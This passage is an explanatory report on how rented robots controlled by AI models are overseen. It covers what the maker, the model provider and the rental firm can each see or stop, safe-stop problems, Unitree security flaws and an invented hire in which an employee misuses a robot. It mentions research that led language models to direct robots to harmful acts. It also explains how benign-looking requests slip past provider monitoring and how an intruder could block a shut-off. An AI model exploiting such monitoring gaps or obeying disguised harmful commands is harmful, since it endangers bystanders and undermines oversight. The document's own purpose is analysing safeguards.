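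| The robot's maker | The serial number, and data that the robot sends back | Build in limits on speed and force, or change the software | Who has hired the robot |
| The model's provider | The account, the requests and any pictures sent with them | Refuse a request or close the account | Whether the robot is real, and who owns it |

The provider is in the best position to recognise a harmful instruction, but only if the instruction looks harmful. "Walk through the door and turn left" looks ordinary unless the provider knows that the door belongs to someone else. Models don't always refuse obviously harmful instructions either. In 2024, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania got language models to direct robots, including a Unitree robot dog, to do harmful things. If the renter uses an open-weight model on a private computer, no provider sees the requests.

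The maker sees less of the purpose but can set limits that apply whichever model controls the robot. In Anthropic's tests, which predate the November comparison, models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints directly, but did much better when they gave instructions to already-trained control software. A maker could build limits into that software, such as slowing the robot when a person comes near, but a renter with full access to the robot might replace the software.

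Stopping a robot can also be harder than stopping a van. In March 2026, four humanoids were performing martial arts in a shopping centre in Linyi when a boy climbed over the safety tape and one of them kicked him. Staff were present, but Liu Xiaocheng of the rental firm told 法治日报 that the robot couldn't break off a movement quickly once it had received the command. Two months later, an operator in Wuhan accidentally put a humanoid into a mode that relaxes its joints, and it lost its balance and fell while getting up. Cutting power to a robot standing beside someone may therefore hurt them. A safe stop has to bring the robot into a stable position, which takes time.

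Responsibility is clearer when the owner supplies the operator. Zhang Li, a law professor, says that under Chinese law the rental firm usually bears most of the liability if its operator makes a mistake, because it provides a service as well as a machine. The event organiser may be liable for poor barriers and the maker for a defect. Zhang does not address who is liable when a robot follows a bad instruction from another company's model. Most rental contracts barely cover even ordinary accidents.

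### Security flaws in the robots

All of these controls work only if strangers can't take over the robot. In September 2025, security researchers reported that someone within Bluetooth range could gain full control of several Unitree models, including the G1 and Go2, and that one infected robot could infect others nearby. Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems and would send out updates. Earlier that year, researchers had found an undocumented remote-access service in an older Unitree robot dog.

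Hire firms hand their robots to strangers for days at a time, so a customer could alter a robot's software and use its camera to watch the next customer's home. An intruder who controls the robot might also block the owner's shut-off command or send false location data. As with a hijacked account, the rental record would then point to an innocent customer. Firms can reduce the risk by installing updates promptly and restoring the original software after every hire. A stop button on the robot's body also helps, provided it works without the main computer.

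### A hypothetical hire, from booking to return

Suppose that a shop manager hires a G1 for two days, without an operator, for 4,000 yuan plus a 5,000 yuan deposit. She connects it to a general AI model through an API so that it can greet customers. This hire is invented, and no firm is known to make all of these checks:

| Step | Check available | Who would do it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
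| Booking | Confirm the shop's registration and ask what the robot is for | The platform or firm taking the order | The manager gives a false purpose |
| Payment | Match the payer to the renter and take the deposit | The rental firm or payment company | An attacker accepts losing the deposit |
| Handover | Compare her face with her ID, record the robot's code and film its condition | The firm that delivers the robot | She lends the robot to someone else |
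| Setting up | Check the floor and the space, and test the stop button | The delivery engineer | She moves the robot afterwards |
| Connecting the model | Verify the account and ask whether it will control a real robot | The model's provider | She uses an open-weight model |
| During the hire | Alert if the robot leaves the shop, and watch for harmful requests | The owner for location, the provider for requests | Each sees only half of what is happening |
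| Return | Inspect the robot, save the records the contract allows and restore the software | The rental firm | A copy of the camera footage remains elsewhere |

Suppose also that on the first night, an employee who knows the account password sends the robot into the neighbouring shop's storeroom to photograph the stock. The owner's tracker may not reveal this, because the storeroom is only a few metres away. The provider receives pictures of shelves and requests to walk along them, just as it would from a robot taking stock.

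If the neighbour's security camera records the robot's code, police can find the owner and then the manager. To find the employee, they need login records from the model's provider, but the rental contract doesn't identify the provider. The rental firm could fix this with little effort by asking at handover which model the customer will use and writing down an account reference. It wouldn't need to see the customer's requests to the model. Police would still have to ask for the logs before the provider deleted them, which OpenAI normally does after 30 days.
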